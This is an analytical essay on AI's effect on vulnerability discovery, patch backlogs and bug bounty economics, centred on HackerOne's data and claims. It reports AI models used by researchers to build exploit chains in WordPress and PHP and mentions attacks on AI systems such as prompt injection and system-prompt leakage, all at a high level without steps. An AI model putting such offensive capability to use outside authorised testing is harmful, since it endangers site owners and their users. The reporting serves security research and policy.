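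In July 2026, Adam Kues of the security company Searchlight Cyber used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to find an exploit chain in WordPress, the software behind many websites. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT* reports that the attack worked against a standard installation and required no account. According to CyberInsider, the model found both the initial database flaw and the complex path from that flaw to running code on the server. Kues had given it a clean copy of the source code and told it not to look for clues in records of past changes.

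Another security company, Calif, then used OpenAI's Codex to extend the attack from WordPress to control of the whole server. Calif's *The WordPress Chain Massacre* says this took less than an hour, while a skilled person would usually need a few weeks. In both cases, as with XBOW's Chrome exploit, specialists chose the target and directed the model, so AI made them much faster but did not replace them.

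HackerOne's position has changed as well. In the post about ARTEMIS, Aggarwal, its chief product officer, described creative chaining as one of the clearest human advantages. In April 2026, when HackerOne (2026) announced a new validation service, she said AI was "increasingly exploiting complex attack paths and multi-step chains." Both statements supported something HackerOne sells, but the WordPress and Chrome cases make the later one more convincing.

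HackerOne also cited a rise in high and critical flaws, to 32 percent of valid findings in March. By Rice's figures, that is about 3,800 serious flaws that month, compared with roughly 1,800 a year earlier if the old share and validity rate applied then. Most of the increase came from the larger number of reports, and a smaller part from the higher share.

Rice attributed the higher share to researchers who use AI to chain minor weaknesses into serious attacks. He did not say how many of the reports described chains. Severity doesn't reliably show how many did, because a critical flaw can be simple. For example, the default password in Wiz's investigation gave full access to an administration page without any chaining.

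### The PHP flaws of October 2026

On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by about 70 percent of websites, released fixes for two critical flaws. Each scored 9.2 out of 10 for severity, according to Qazinform's *AI uncovers critical flaws in software powering much of the web*, and could let an attacker take over a server without logging in. Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* reported that the affected versions went back more than ten years.

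Calif found the flaws first and built working attacks in early August, using both AI and human expertise, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*. OpenAI and Wiz, which Google now owns, later found them independently with AI tools. Wiz used Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mint's *PHP2Shell vulnerability* reported that Google said its AI also helped assess the flaws and check the fixes.

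Researchers had identified some of the underlying problems in 2024 but thought they were too complex to exploit. Wiz said that one researcher with AI had done in a week what would previously have taken a world-class team months. This estimate doesn't come from a controlled comparison, but the earlier decision to leave the problems alone suggests that the work was difficult.

AI can therefore help find serious bugs as well as minor ones. Anthropic had already reported in April that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to.

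The two PHP flaws are still a different kind of problem from the refund. They involve unsafe use of memory, which is wrong in any program, so a model can detect it without information about how a particular business works. A researcher who specializes in severe or technically difficult flaws may face AI competition sooner than one who knows how a shop handles returns.

The skill of the people using the models still mattered. Calif researcher Ryan Austin cautioned that no model finds every bug "with simple prompts." All three groups that found the PHP flaws had security specialists who could direct the search and check the results.

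## Deciding what to fix, and why backlogs grow

Once the PHP fixes came out, every organization that used the language had to decide how quickly to install them and what other work to interrupt. Sprague told Help Net Security that people will keep doing much of this work, because it requires understanding the organization and someone has to take responsibility for the decision.

### Two flaws with the same score

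Suppose the online shop uses the same faulty search tool on its public website and on a test system for its staff. An attacker can read the whole database in both places without logging in, so a formula based only on the flaw gives both the same high severity. The numbers below are invented.

| | Public website | Staff test system |
|---|---|---|
| Who can reach it | Anyone on the internet | Staff on the office network |
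| Data | 200,000 customers' orders and addresses | Made-up orders |
| Chance of an attack within a year | 20% | 1% |
| Loss if it happens | $500,000 | $5,000 |
| Expected loss | $100,000 | $50 |

The shop should clearly fix the website first, but other facts could narrow the gap. If the website already has a filter that stops nine in ten attacks of this kind, its expected loss drops to $10,000. If a developer copied the real customer database to the test system last month, the expected loss there rises to $5,000. CVSS, the severity formula, has optional fields for these facts, but someone has to know them and enter them.

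In June 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) turned part of this reasoning into a rule, ordering civilian federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and let lower-risk ones wait. The order bases deadlines on real-world risk instead of severity scores (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*). Agencies must consider whether a system faces the internet, whether attackers have already used the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. A flaw that meets all four criteria needs a fix within three days. At one large agency, only 1 percent of flaws were that urgent and 60 percent could wait for the next system upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*.

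CISA's four criteria don't include the data a system holds, so they would miss the copied customer database. They also suit published products better than a company's own code. CISA's catalog of published flaws that attackers have used would not include a refund flaw in one shop's website.

### Missing information and responsibility

In her TechRadar article, Sprague listed facts that AI rarely has, such as which services earn revenue, where the company keeps regulated data and which protections already exist. A company can give AI all of these facts. CISA's order requires agencies to label each system that outsiders can reach with its owner, environment, exposure and type, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*. Software can then sort flaws by exposure without understanding what the agency does.

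HackerOne sells a product, H1 Remediation, that works in a similar way. Prins explains in *Fixing the Fix Gap* that it collects past incidents and business information from a customer's internal tools and adds them to each report. This part of the human advantage should therefore shrink as companies write more down, though their records may be poor. Mondaq's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* warns that even the information for CISA's criteria may be incomplete or hard to verify.

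Brian Blakley, the security chief at Bellini Capital, previously worked for a company that processed $50 billion a year in online payments. In Help Net Security's *Bellini Capital CISO on AI security governance* (2026), he said that a delayed patch there was usually a deliberate choice between the risk of an attack and the cost of interrupting payments. A model could estimate both, but however good its estimates are, the company still has to give someone the authority to choose and hold that person to account for the result.

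A person can be responsible for a decision without judging it well. If a model ranks 500 findings and a manager approves the whole list in an afternoon, the manager is accountable for decisions that rest mostly on the model's ranking. In Help Net Security's *Automation, AI agents or people?* (2026), Rob Chapman of the security software company ArmorCode said he would leave the acceptance of risk to people but keep looking for decisions that software could take over.

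Many organizations haven't settled who is responsible. In HackerOne's survey of security leaders, 39 percent said the chief information security officer takes the blame when AI gets a security decision wrong, but only 10 percent had a formal framework for who owns such decisions. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISO Accountability Needs an Operating Model, Not a Liability Shield* describes a survey by the cloud company Fastly in which 73 percent of organizations held that officer ultimately accountable for a breach. In the same survey, 43 percent said ownership was clear and an equal share said it was not.

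Sean Atkinson, security chief at the nonprofit Center for Internet Security, wants every postponed fix to have a named owner, a written reason and an expiry date. In *Security Stagflation*, he also suggests that the decision to postpone should reopen automatically if attackers start using the flaw. Blakley adds that a company should never count an accepted risk as fixed, because signing off on a flaw doesn't remove it.

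### How repairs can get faster while the backlog grows

In HackerOne's survey, 58 percent of security leaders, or about 64 of the 111, said product delivery or business priorities delay fixes for critical and high-severity flaws. Some of those delays may be as sensible as the ones Blakley described, but the reports stay open in the meantime:

Backlog at the end = backlog at the start + new valid reports − reports fixed

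Repair time doesn't appear in this formula. A team can repair each flaw faster and still fall behind if it fixes fewer flaws than arrive. Average repair time can also fall when no single repair has become faster, as in this invented example.

| Per month | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New valid reports | 100 | 180 |
| Easy repairs, 20 days each | 45 | 88 |
| Hard repairs, 160 days each | 45 | 22 |
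| Total repairs | 90 | 110 |
| Average repair time | 90 days | 48 days |
| Growth in the backlog | 10 | 70 |

The team now makes more easy repairs and fewer hard ones, so the average falls by almost half. The hard flaws it hasn't fixed don't count towards the average. Prins thinks something like this is happening on HackerOne, where teams are "fixing the easy things faster." The growth rates in the example are close to those Rice gave for March 2026, when valid reports had grown by about three quarters in a year but repairs by only 19 percent.

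HackerOne's 2026 report shows that the average time to resolve a vulnerability report fell from 135 to 62 days over two years, and that the time for critical flaws fell by 61 percent. Over the same period, the number of open valid reports rose by 131 percent.

If customers fixed every valid report in about the average time, the number of open reports would equal the number arriving each day multiplied by the average number of days they stay open. The average time is now 46 percent of what it was, so valid reports would need to have grown fivefold to raise the backlog by 131 percent. By Sprague's figures, they have grown only 1.9-fold since January 2025. The periods don't match exactly, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many reports are waiting far longer than 62 days. New customers may also have added to the backlog, since each brings its own open reports.

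Seventy percent of security leaders say findings arrive faster than their teams can fix them. That is consistent with these data, but it doesn't show how far behind the teams are.

Evidence from other companies is mixed on repair times but clearer on backlogs. Synack, another security testing company, saw its customers' average repair time fall from 63 days in 2024 to 38 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026). But Verizon's annual study of data breaches found that the time to fix a flaw fully rose from 32 to 43 days, and that organizations fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws in CISA's catalog in 2025, down from 38 percent. The repair times may differ partly because Verizon counts a published flaw as fixed only when an organization has dealt with it everywhere, which can mean updating thousands of machines.

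Help Net Security's *Security debt is becoming a governance issue for CISOs* (2026) reports that 82 percent of the organizations studied by the testing company Veracode had at least one flaw open for more than a year, up from 74 percent. One old flaw is enough to put an organization in that group, so the figure is a poor measure of backlog size.

Some old flaws are also left open on purpose. When the scanning company Detectify examined its customers' systems, 86 to 97 percent of the open critical and high-severity flaws were more than 90 days old, depending on the region. Zorz (2026) pointed out in *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* that some may be on systems due for retirement or protected in other ways. A count on a single day also overrepresents flaws that take long to fix, because those fixed quickly are no longer on the list.

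### The 29-fold figure

HackerOne has published several figures for critical flaws that don't seem to match.

| Source | Period | Time to fix a critical flaw | Open critical flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggarwal and Singh | Year to March 2026 | Down about 73% | About 25 times as many |
| Sprague, July | Past year | Down about 70% | More, no figure |
| Prins | Past year | No figure | 29 times as many |
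| Sprague, September | Past year | Down about 50% | Nearly 29 times as many |
| 2026 report | Two years | Down 61% | 2.2 times as many (up 123%) |

The last two rows can describe the same backlog only if customers cleared about 92 percent of their open critical flaws in the first year, because the number of these flaws grew 29-fold in the second year but only 2.2-fold over both years. HackerOne has never said this happened.

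A likelier explanation is that the larger figures leave out older flaws. Aggarwal and Singh's *Finding Fast, Fixing Slow* reports a "cumulative backlog" and covers the 12 months to March 2026. If they counted only reports that arrived in those 12 months, their backlog began near zero, and almost any growth would look enormous.

Prins's numbers fit this explanation. He wrote that the share of critical findings that customers resolved fell from over 85 percent to under 44 percent. Suppose 100 critical reports arrive every month and the share left unfixed rises evenly from 15 to 56 percent over a year. If no flaws were open at the start, the backlog would grow from 15 after the first month to 426 after the twelfth, about 28 times as many. If 400 older flaws were already open, it would grow from 415 to 826, about twice as many. The growth multiple therefore depends heavily on the starting count,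 which HackerOne hasn't published, so this explanation remains an inference.

The falling resolution rate may also be partly an illusion. If HackerOne grouped reports by the month they arrived, customers had almost a year to fix the first group and only a few weeks to fix the last. The last group would have a low resolution rate and include only quick fixes, even if customers worked exactly as before. This would also explain why Aggarwal and Singh found a 46 percent fall in monthly fixes, while Rice reported a 19 percent rise at about the same time.

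The 123 percent figure is therefore the better guide to how much the critical backlog has grown. The drop from 135 to 62 days could have the same problem as the resolution rate, because HackerOne doesn't say whether it grouped those reports by when they arrived or when they were fixed.

### How well AI writes and checks fixes

AI has become much better at writing fixes. IT Brew's *In 2026, AI dominated cybersecurity*, a year-end article based partly on an interview with Sprague, therefore oversimplifies when it says AI made it much cheaper to find flaws but not to fix them.

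DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a contest in which AI systems had to find and repair flaws that the organizers had planted in open-source software. In an earlier post, Aggarwal and Singh compared the 2024 round with the one held a year later. The share of planted flaws that the systems found rose from 37 to 86 percent, and the share they patched rose from 25 to 68 percent. This means they patched about four fifths of the flaws they found, up from about two thirds. The finalists also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and patched 11 of them. These results are more than a year old, and today's models are stronger.

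But a patch does nothing until an organization installs it. Atkinson notes that engineers still have to check the patch, test whether it breaks anything, schedule a release and confirm that users have updated. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their software. According to the project's first report, in May 2026, less than 1 percent of the flaws found had a patch. That figure is probably low partly because the project was only weeks old.

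Checking a patch can require the same knowledge as finding the flaw. Suppose the shop asks a model to stop customers from keeping their $10 reward after they return a coat. The model might change the refund system to cancel every recent credit. That would stop the original trick, and a test that repeated it would pass. But customers would also lose any $10 credit they had received as an apology for late delivery, and the test would miss this unless someone had told the model about apology credits.

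Sprague argues that AI can draft a patch but not certify it, because a model that checks its own work may overlook the same thing twice. This is a good reason for an independent check, but it doesn't show that a person has to do it. In her July article, Sprague accepted "a different model, a different method or a different mind" as an independent reviewer. A company may still want a person to approve the release, so that somebody is responsible if it goes wrong.

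### Is the value moving to confirmation and repair?

Sprague told Help Net Security that as reports increase, value shifts to establishing which risks are real and getting them fixed. HackerOne sells both services, and Prins used the 29-fold figure to introduce H1 Remediation.

Organizations that sell nothing similar have the same problem. The US National Vulnerability Database adds details such as severity ratings to records of published flaws. According to Atkinson, its analysts processed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, about 45 percent more than in any previous year, and still fell behind. Since April 2026 they have prioritized flaws that attackers already use and flaws in software that matters most to the government. The volunteers behind curl needed their month-long pause even though the reports they received had improved.

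FIRST, an international association of security response teams, expects about 66,000 published flaws in 2026, but only about 7 percent of this year's are likely to be exploited or already have been. The number that organizations urgently need to patch has therefore stayed almost flat. Atkinson largely accepts this but says the hard part is telling which 7 percent matter. Both views support Sprague on the value of confirming risk, but FIRST's figures also mean that a growing backlog doesn't necessarily make a company much less safe.

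Some fixes don't need that judgment. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects AI to cause a "patch wave," a surge of urgent software updates, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'*. The agency advises organizations to turn on automatic updates and install new versions by default, SQ Magazine reported. For many published products, this takes less work than assessing each flaw. Automatic updates don't help with a flaw in a company's own refund system, because no supplier will send a fix.

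Confirming a flaw may also be a smaller part of the delay than Sprague suggests. In the TechRadar article she called validation "the choke point," and security leaders in HackerOne's survey said they take an average of 30 hours to validate a critical finding. If that is elapsed time, it is about 8 percent of 15 days, the upper limit Rice gave for the median time to repair a critical flaw. Most of the wait would then come later, while the flaw competes with other work or engineers write and test the fix. If the leaders meant 30 hours of staff time, validation is expensive, and a service that shortens it could be worth a lot.

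Skipping validation causes problems too. *Nearly half of big firms shelve or close vulnerability findings* (Zorz, 2026) reports, from a survey of 214 experts, that nearly half of large companies close or shelve findings they haven't confirmed. Some of those findings are probably real flaws that no longer appear in any backlog.

The evidence therefore supports Sprague's view that finding a flaw is a smaller part of the work than it used to be, but it doesn't show that bug bounty researchers or HackerOne will be paid for the rest. An outside researcher can prove that an attack works and propose a fix, but can't schedule the shop's next release or accept a risk on its behalf. Much of the added value may go to engineers and managers inside the company. Researchers can earn some of it through rewards like the $2,000 Google offers for medium-severity Chrome flaws that come with a fix.

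## Whether paying a crowd of researchers still works

Most bug bounties still reward people for finding flaws, and HackerOne's customers are spending more on them. Sprague told Help Net Security that AI strengthens the crowdsourced approach, even though it lowers the value of routine findings. She cited growing payouts, the larger number of AI systems that researchers can test, and the variety among people, which she doubts adding more AI models can match.

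### A strong half-year after a weak one

Sprague says payouts were 26 percent higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and that growth accelerated in the third quarter. Her TechRadar article puts researchers' first-half earnings at more than $47 million, which implies about $37 million for the first half of 2025. HackerOne reported payouts of $81 million for the 12 months to June 2025 and, in its 2026 report, $89.1 million for the next 12. Subtracting the first-half figures leaves about $44 million for the second half of 2024 and about $42 million for the second half of 2025.

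| Period | Payouts | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | about $44 million | not known |
| January–June 2025 | about $37 million | not known |
| July–December 2025 | about $42 million | −4% |
| January–June 2026 | about $47 million | +26% |

Payouts apparently fell slightly in late 2025, and the 26 percent rise is measured from the weakest of the four half-years. Over the full 12 months, payouts rose 10 percent, compared with the 13 percent HackerOne reported for the year before.

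The totals may not cover the same things. The annual figures cover bounties, with bonuses included for 2025, while Sprague's figure covers researchers' earnings on the platform. If she included fees for other work, such as penetration tests, the split between half-years would change.

Most of the annual increase came from a larger number of valid reports. Customers paid an average of $954 per valid report in the first year ($81 million divided by 84,900 reports) and $966 in the second ($89.1 million divided by 92,194). That 1.3 percent rise was probably less than inflation. These averages are lower than the average bounty, which HackerOne put at $1,090 in the first year, because some valid reports earn nothing, such as those sent to unpaid disclosure programs.

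Seven of the 12 months in the later year came before February's surge, so the averages are a poor guide to what has happened since. By Sprague's figures, valid reports in late 2026 were at 1.9 times their January 2025 level. If that January was typical of its half-year, customers would now have to pay about $35 million a quarter to keep the average payout per valid report unchanged. In the first half of 2026 they paid about $23.5 million a quarter. Sprague gave no amount for the third quarter, so it isn't clear whether payouts have kept pace with valid reports.

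### Who gets the money

Sprague acknowledged in the TechRadar article that a rising total doesn't mean most researchers earn more. She wrote that people who made a living from routine findings are affected first, while the work of those who can chain weaknesses or reason about business logic is becoming worth more.

HackerOne's 2025 report gives some idea of how unequal earnings were before the surge. The top earner made $1.08 million in 12 months, while the average researcher made $39,500 and the median researcher made $13,800. The top 100 earned a combined $31.8 million. HackerOne calls them "all-time earners," so that total may cover more than one year, but if they earned it all in those 12 months, 100 people received 39 percent of the money.

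Even the median may be too high, because both it and the average probably leave out many people with small earnings. If $39,500 were the average for everyone who earned a bounty, only about 2,050 people would have shared the $81 million. But 1,825 researchers with at least one recent valid report answered HackerOne's survey that summer. That would imply a response rate of nearly 90%, which is rare for an online survey.

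Bug bounties are a side income for many researchers. In the same survey, 31 percent spent one to nine hours a week on hacking and only 29 percent spent 30 hours or more. Someone who earned the median of $13,800 by working 15 hours a week for 50 weeks would have made about $18 an hour before taxes and the cost of tools.

With earnings this concentrated, the total can rise while most researchers earn less. If the top 100 had earned 40 percent more in the year to June 2026, they would have taken $44.5 million of the $89.1 million, and everyone else's combined earnings would have fallen 9 percent, from $49.2 million to $44.6 million. HackerOne could show whether something like this happened by publishing the median again.

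tl;dr sec's *Hugging Face Technical Report, AWSHound, OWASP Agentic Skills Top 10*, an August 2026 issue of a security newsletter, describes such a split. Its author thinks top researchers now profit more than ever from AI and automation, which makes it harder for newcomers to break in. That is an informed impression, without earnings data behind it.

HackerOne's older figures are also a problem for Sprague's view that deeper work gains value. In the year to June 2025, valid reports of business logic flaws rose 19 percent, but total rewards for them fell 5 percent, so the average reward dropped by about 20 percent, to $1,131. Over the same period, the average for cross-site scripting, the most familiar routine bug, rose by about 8 percent to $635. Business logic flaws still paid more, but the gap was narrowing. HackerOne concluded that programs were not consistently treating them as premium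 findings. Programs may have changed their approach since February, when routine bugs became much easier to find.

### What customers get for their money

HackerOne estimates that its customers avoided $3 billion in losses in the year to June 2025, or $15 for every dollar they invested. That implies total spending of about $200 million, less than half of it on bounties. HackerOne calculated the $3 billion from the number of valid flaws, the estimated chance that a flaw leads to an incident, and average breach costs published by IBM, not from observed losses. HackerOne also counts the full saving from a flaw even if the customer's own AI scan might have caught it the next day, so the estimate can't show whether a crowd is still worth paying once such scans are cheap.

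Bounty cuts are a better test of whether paying researchers works. HackerOne examined 68 cases between 2018 and 2025 in which a program cut its bounties by at least 20 percent, and compared the 12 weeks before each cut with the 12 weeks after. Valid reports fell by an average of 22 percent, and reports of critical flaws fell by half. Researchers seem to respond to money, especially those who find the most serious flaws.

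The comparison has no control group of similar programs that kept their bounties the same. Some programs may have cut bounties because researchers had already found most of the bugs, in which case reports would have fallen anyway. The cases also predate the surge. Since then, curl, whose code anyone can scan, has received more good reports without paying for them.

The crowd also depends on a small number of large programs. SC Media's *HackerOne bug bounties increase* reports that the 100 largest programs paid $51 million of the $81 million. HackerOne had more than 1,950 programs, so the others paid about $16,000 each on average. If a few dozen large companies decided their own tools found enough bugs, total payouts could fall quickly even if the small programs stayed open.

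The security firm Sophos, which pays bounties, gives reasons to keep doing so in *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*. Outsiders test products in configurations that Sophos can't fully reproduce in-house, and they do it all year, while a commissioned test covers only a short period. But Sophos also found that some researchers go after large numbers of easy flaws, which skews the results towards low severity. These low-severity findings are the easiest for AI scans to replace.

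### Are there more AI systems to test?

Sprague also argued that companies keep giving researchers new things to examine. She said the number of programs with AI systems in scope had doubled in two years, while valid AI vulnerability reports had risen 222 percent.

A year earlier, HackerOne had announced a 210 percent rise in a single year. If both figures start from the same number in 2024, for every 100 reports in 2024 there were 310 in 2025 and 322 in 2026. The latest year would then have added only about 4 percent. Valid reports of all kinds grew by almost 9 percent in the latest year, so AI flaws would have become a slightly smaller share of the total.

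HackerOne has probably changed its definitions, though. The 2025 report counted 1,121 programs with AI in scope "or with a Valid AI Report," up 270 percent from about 300 the year before. If the number had only doubled from 300 by 2026, more than 500 programs would have dropped AI in one year, which is hard to believe. Sprague's figure may cover only programs that list AI systems in their scope. The press release for the 2025 report added to the confusion by describing all 1,121 programs as having "included AI in scope."

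The categories of flaws differ too. The 2026 report gives growth rates for "system prompt leakage" and "misinformation," neither of which had its own category in the 2025 report's chart. If HackerOne re-sorted the 2024 reports under the new categories, the starting number may have changed, and the 4 percent figure holds only if that number stayed the same. HackerOne could clear this up by publishing the number of AI vulnerability reports for each of the three years.

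The figures for 2025 do support Sprague on one point. A new type of system gave researchers more work and better pay for each finding, at least for a while. Total rewards for AI vulnerability reports rose 339 percent, faster than the number of reports, so the average reward rose by about 42 percent. But only 19 percent of the researchers HackerOne surveyed that year were testing AI systems, while 96 percent tested web applications. AI work could make up for lost income from routine web bugs only if many more researchers learned to do it.

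### What a crowd adds to a model

In her July article for Infosecurity Magazine, Sprague argued that running one model a hundred times produces "variations of one kind," while thousands of independent researchers have starting points that no model shares. Here is an invented example of how this could work.

A program has 100 undiscovered flaws. On each run, an AI model has a 50 percent chance of finding each of 60 flaws, but it can never find the other 40. Each person has a 5 percent chance of finding each of the 100 flaws, regardless of what other people find or miss.

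| Runs or people | Flaws the model finds | Flaws the people find |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 5 |
| 5 | 58 | 23 |
| 20 | 60 | 64 |
| 50 | 60 | 92 |

One run of the model finds more flaws than five people do, but more runs soon stop helping, and 20 people find more than the model does. If the company runs the model first and fixes the 60 flaws it finds, 20 people will still find about 26 of the remaining 40. The company then pays the crowd for 26 flaws instead of 64. Paying a crowd could therefore still work while AI reduces what many researchers earn from it.

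The crowd's variety also depends on unpaid work. The 50 people make 250 finds, but these cover only 92 different flaws. The other 158 are duplicates, which earn nothing. A company that hired the same 50 people would have to pay for all their time.

Each additional person also finds fewer flaws. After 20 people have searched, 36 flaws remain, and the next researcher like them can expect to find fewer than two. A newcomer who works differently and has a 20 percent chance of finding each remaining flaw would find about seven. A program that has been open for years may therefore gain more from one person with an unusual background than from three more like those it already attracts.

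GitHub's *Two years of bounties* (2016) reports that 58 researchers shared $95,300 for 102 medium- to high-risk flaws, an average of $934 per flaw and fewer than two flaws per researcher. GitHub sorted through 7,050 submissions to find them. The low number of flaws per researcher fits the idea that a program needs many people who each find a little, though a few of the 58 may have found most of the flaws. The figures also predate the AI tools that might find some of those flaws today.

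HackerOne's researchers come from varied backgrounds. Nearly half of those it surveyed in 2025 called themselves independent researchers, over a third were security professionals and about a tenth were students. One was a pharmacist and another worked on an assembly line. But almost all of those surveyed tested web applications, which suggests that their skills are less varied than their careers.

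Some newcomers may have an advantage with new technology. Dave Gerry, the chief executive of Bugcrowd, told IT Brew that young people are better at newer attacks such as prompt injection, and that under-18s are one of the fastest-growing groups on the platform. Like Sprague, Gerry profits from a large crowd, and he did not compare what younger and older researchers find. If he is right, programs could lose some of the variety they pay for, because identity checks and Signal thresholds keep many newcomers out.

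### Do different models miss the same bugs?

The example above assumes that the model has fixed blind spots and that people have none in common. The test of six AI agents on 132 business logic flaws lets us check part of this. Each agent attempted each flaw twice, and 231 of the 1,584 attempts succeeded. If success in one attempt had been unrelated to success in the others, the agents would together have found about 113 of the flaws. They found 63, because they kept succeeding on the same flaws and failing on the same others.

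Sprague's argument predicts this, but shared blind spots are not the only possible explanation. Some flaws are harder to find than others, and people would tend to miss those too. In the university network test, eight of the ten professionals found the same flaw in a remote-control tool. The agents' test included no people, so it can't show whether six professionals would have overlapped less than the six agents did.

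Adding models helped somewhat. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded in 61 attempts, so it found at most 61 flaws, and at least 35. The other five agents therefore added between 2 and 28. A company that uses several models will probably find more flaws than a company that uses one, but far fewer than the number of models would suggest.

Evidence from outside the laboratory supports the same conclusion. Three groups using AI found the same two critical PHP flaws within months of each other, with models from more than one company. The duplicate reports that Lee described in open-source programs are similar evidence. People who run AI scanners on the same code may have very different backgrounds, but they submit similar reports because they use similar tools. Sprague's case for the crowd is weaker when nearly 90 percent of its members use frontier models, unless they use them in different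 ways.

When a model misses a security flaw, the cause may be how somebody set it up rather than the model itself. PentesterLab (2026), a company that trains security testers, argues that most of the work of turning a model into a useful security researcher goes into the system around it, including how it logs in, chooses targets, remembers what it has tried and checks its own results. For example, ABSENTIA, the system that looks for access control flaws, found 19 flaws, at least 16 of which a plain agent using the same model had missed.

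The best reply to Sprague is that a company could run one model with 20 different sets of tools and instructions and get some of the variety she credits to people. She partly concedes this when she accepts a different model or method as an independent check. Her remaining argument is that somebody has to invent the methods. A bounty gives thousands of outsiders a reason to try, and the company pays only those whose methods work. The crowd might then consist mostly of people who build and direct AI systems, and a company could still hire the best of them.

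HackerOne records duplicate reports, so it already has much of the data needed to measure how varied its crowd is. It could publish the share of valid flaws that only one person found, and how that share has changed since February. If the share has held steady for serious flaws, researchers are still finding different things, but if it has collapsed, they have become more like repeated runs of one model.

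### HackerOne's AI testers and the researchers' reports

HackerOne also sells AI agents that do some of the same work as its researchers. In January 2026 it launched Agentic PTaaS, a penetration testing service that combines AI agents with human experts. The agents were "trained and refined using proprietary exploit intelligence" from years of testing real companies' systems, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne brings Agentic PTaaS to continuous, expert-validated pentesting*.

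Researchers wanted to know where that intelligence came from. Xakep, a Russian security magazine, reported in February that a former HackerOne researcher who uses the name YShahinzadeh publicly said he hoped the company had not trained its agents on his reports. Sprague replied on LinkedIn that HackerOne does not train generative AI models on researchers' reports or customers' confidential data, either itself or through suppliers. She also ruled out using the reports to fine-tune models (adjust existing models with additional examples). SC Media's *HackerOne clarifies AI training stance amid researcher concerns* reports the same denial.

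Rival platforms used the occasion to reassure researchers. Stijn Jans, founder of the bug bounty company Intigriti, told researchers that their work belonged to them. Bugcrowd's *Statement of principles* bars third parties from training AI models on customer or researcher data, but that provision does not cover training by Bugcrowd itself.

The dispute matters for the crowd model because a good report can teach the reader how to find similar flaws elsewhere. Suppose a researcher earns $1,000 for a new way to get around a refund approval, and 50 other companies have the same weakness. The researcher could report it to each one that runs a bounty program. But if HackerOne's agents learned the method from the first report and tested all 50 companies, the $1,000 paid for one bug would be all the researcher earned from it.

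HackerOne could use a report in this way without training a model on it. An employee could read it and write a new test for the agents to run, or the agents could look it up in a database. The CyberSec Guru's *What Happened to HackerOne?*, a detailed account on a small security site, distinguishes training a model on a report from giving it the report as context for one task. According to its summary of HackerOne's documentation, the testing agents have no access to reports from the platform unless a user supplies one, for example to check whether a fix works. The documentation also says the company's security intelligence comes from methods written by experts, not from confidential reports. If that is accurate, the agents don't look up reports in a database, but the experts could still apply what they learned from reading reports, as any experienced tester would.

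HackerOne does use submissions as context for other tasks. In *Responsible AI at HackerOne*, Singh and Prins (2026) list researchers' submissions among the data the company's AI systems process, and say that its model suppliers are not allowed to keep the data or train on it. They also promise that HackerOne won't train generative AI on "confidential customer or researcher data." That wording may be narrower than Sprague's, since a report that a company has published is no longer confidential. But anyone else can train a model on a published report, so the difference may matter little in practice.

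The promise also doesn't cover every kind of AI. HackerOne says in *Hai Security & Trust* that it has used machine learning for many years to classify vulnerabilities, separately from the language models behind its assistant, Hai. It also says that if it ever considered training language models on customers' confidential data, it would ask those customers for permission, but it doesn't mention asking researchers.

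After the dispute, HackerOne said it would update its terms, and new ones took effect on 11 May. The terms for researchers (HackerOne, 2026) do not contain Sprague's promise. Under them, HackerOne doesn't own researchers' data but has a permanent, irrevocable license to use it for its business, including to develop products. On AI, the terms refer researchers to the company's documentation, which HackerOne can presumably change more easily than a contract.

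HackerOne gives customers a contractual promise about AI training, while researchers have to rely mainly on blog posts, documentation and a statement on LinkedIn. HackerOne's *Customer Artificial Intelligence (AI) Terms and Conditions* (2026) commit the company not to train shared or general-purpose models on customers' input without their explicit consent. However, a later clause lets HackerOne use the input to improve machine learning features other than generative AI.

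HackerOne is stricter with companies that use its platform to test their own AI hacking tools. HackerOne's *Commercial Community Member (CCM) Terms and Conditions* (2026) forbid them to train machine learning models on platform data, or to use non-public material from the platform to build a competing product, unless HackerOne or the program allows it. These rules protect researchers' reports from those companies and also protect HackerOne's own testing business. HackerOne's terms for researchers do not place an equally clear restriction on HackerOne itself.

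HackerOne's marketing has sustained the suspicion. In November 2026, its *H1 Continuous Testing* still described the agents as "trained and refined using proprietary exploit intelligence," the phrase that started the dispute. Its *Agentic Pentesting* says each engagement makes the system smarter. In August, tl;dr sec summarized a complaint from Joel Margolis, a bug bounty researcher since 2017, that HackerOne had also advertised training on "12+ years of real-world vulnerability data." The company's founders withdrew that claim only after researchers objected.

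None of this shows that HackerOne trained a generative model on researchers' reports, and its denials have been specific. The advertisements may exaggerate how much the agents learned from past work. The newsletter's author disagreed with Margolis about HackerOne's triage agent, which the author thought sounded like an ordinary use of a language model that needs no special training. But the author thought it would be illogical for a bug bounty platform not to build AI testers from its unique data, because software earns better margins than independent researchers and is easier to control.

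Margolis concluded that companies would do better to build their own bug bounty platforms using modern language models than to pay HackerOne's fees. Paying a crowd could therefore keep working even if HackerOne lost business. Curl left HackerOne but came back after a month for the better tools, which suggests that leaving is harder than it sounds. Researchers can also take their reports to another platform, but only if the programs they want to test are there. HackerOne could give researchers much less reason to leave by adding Sprague's February promise to the terms they must accept.
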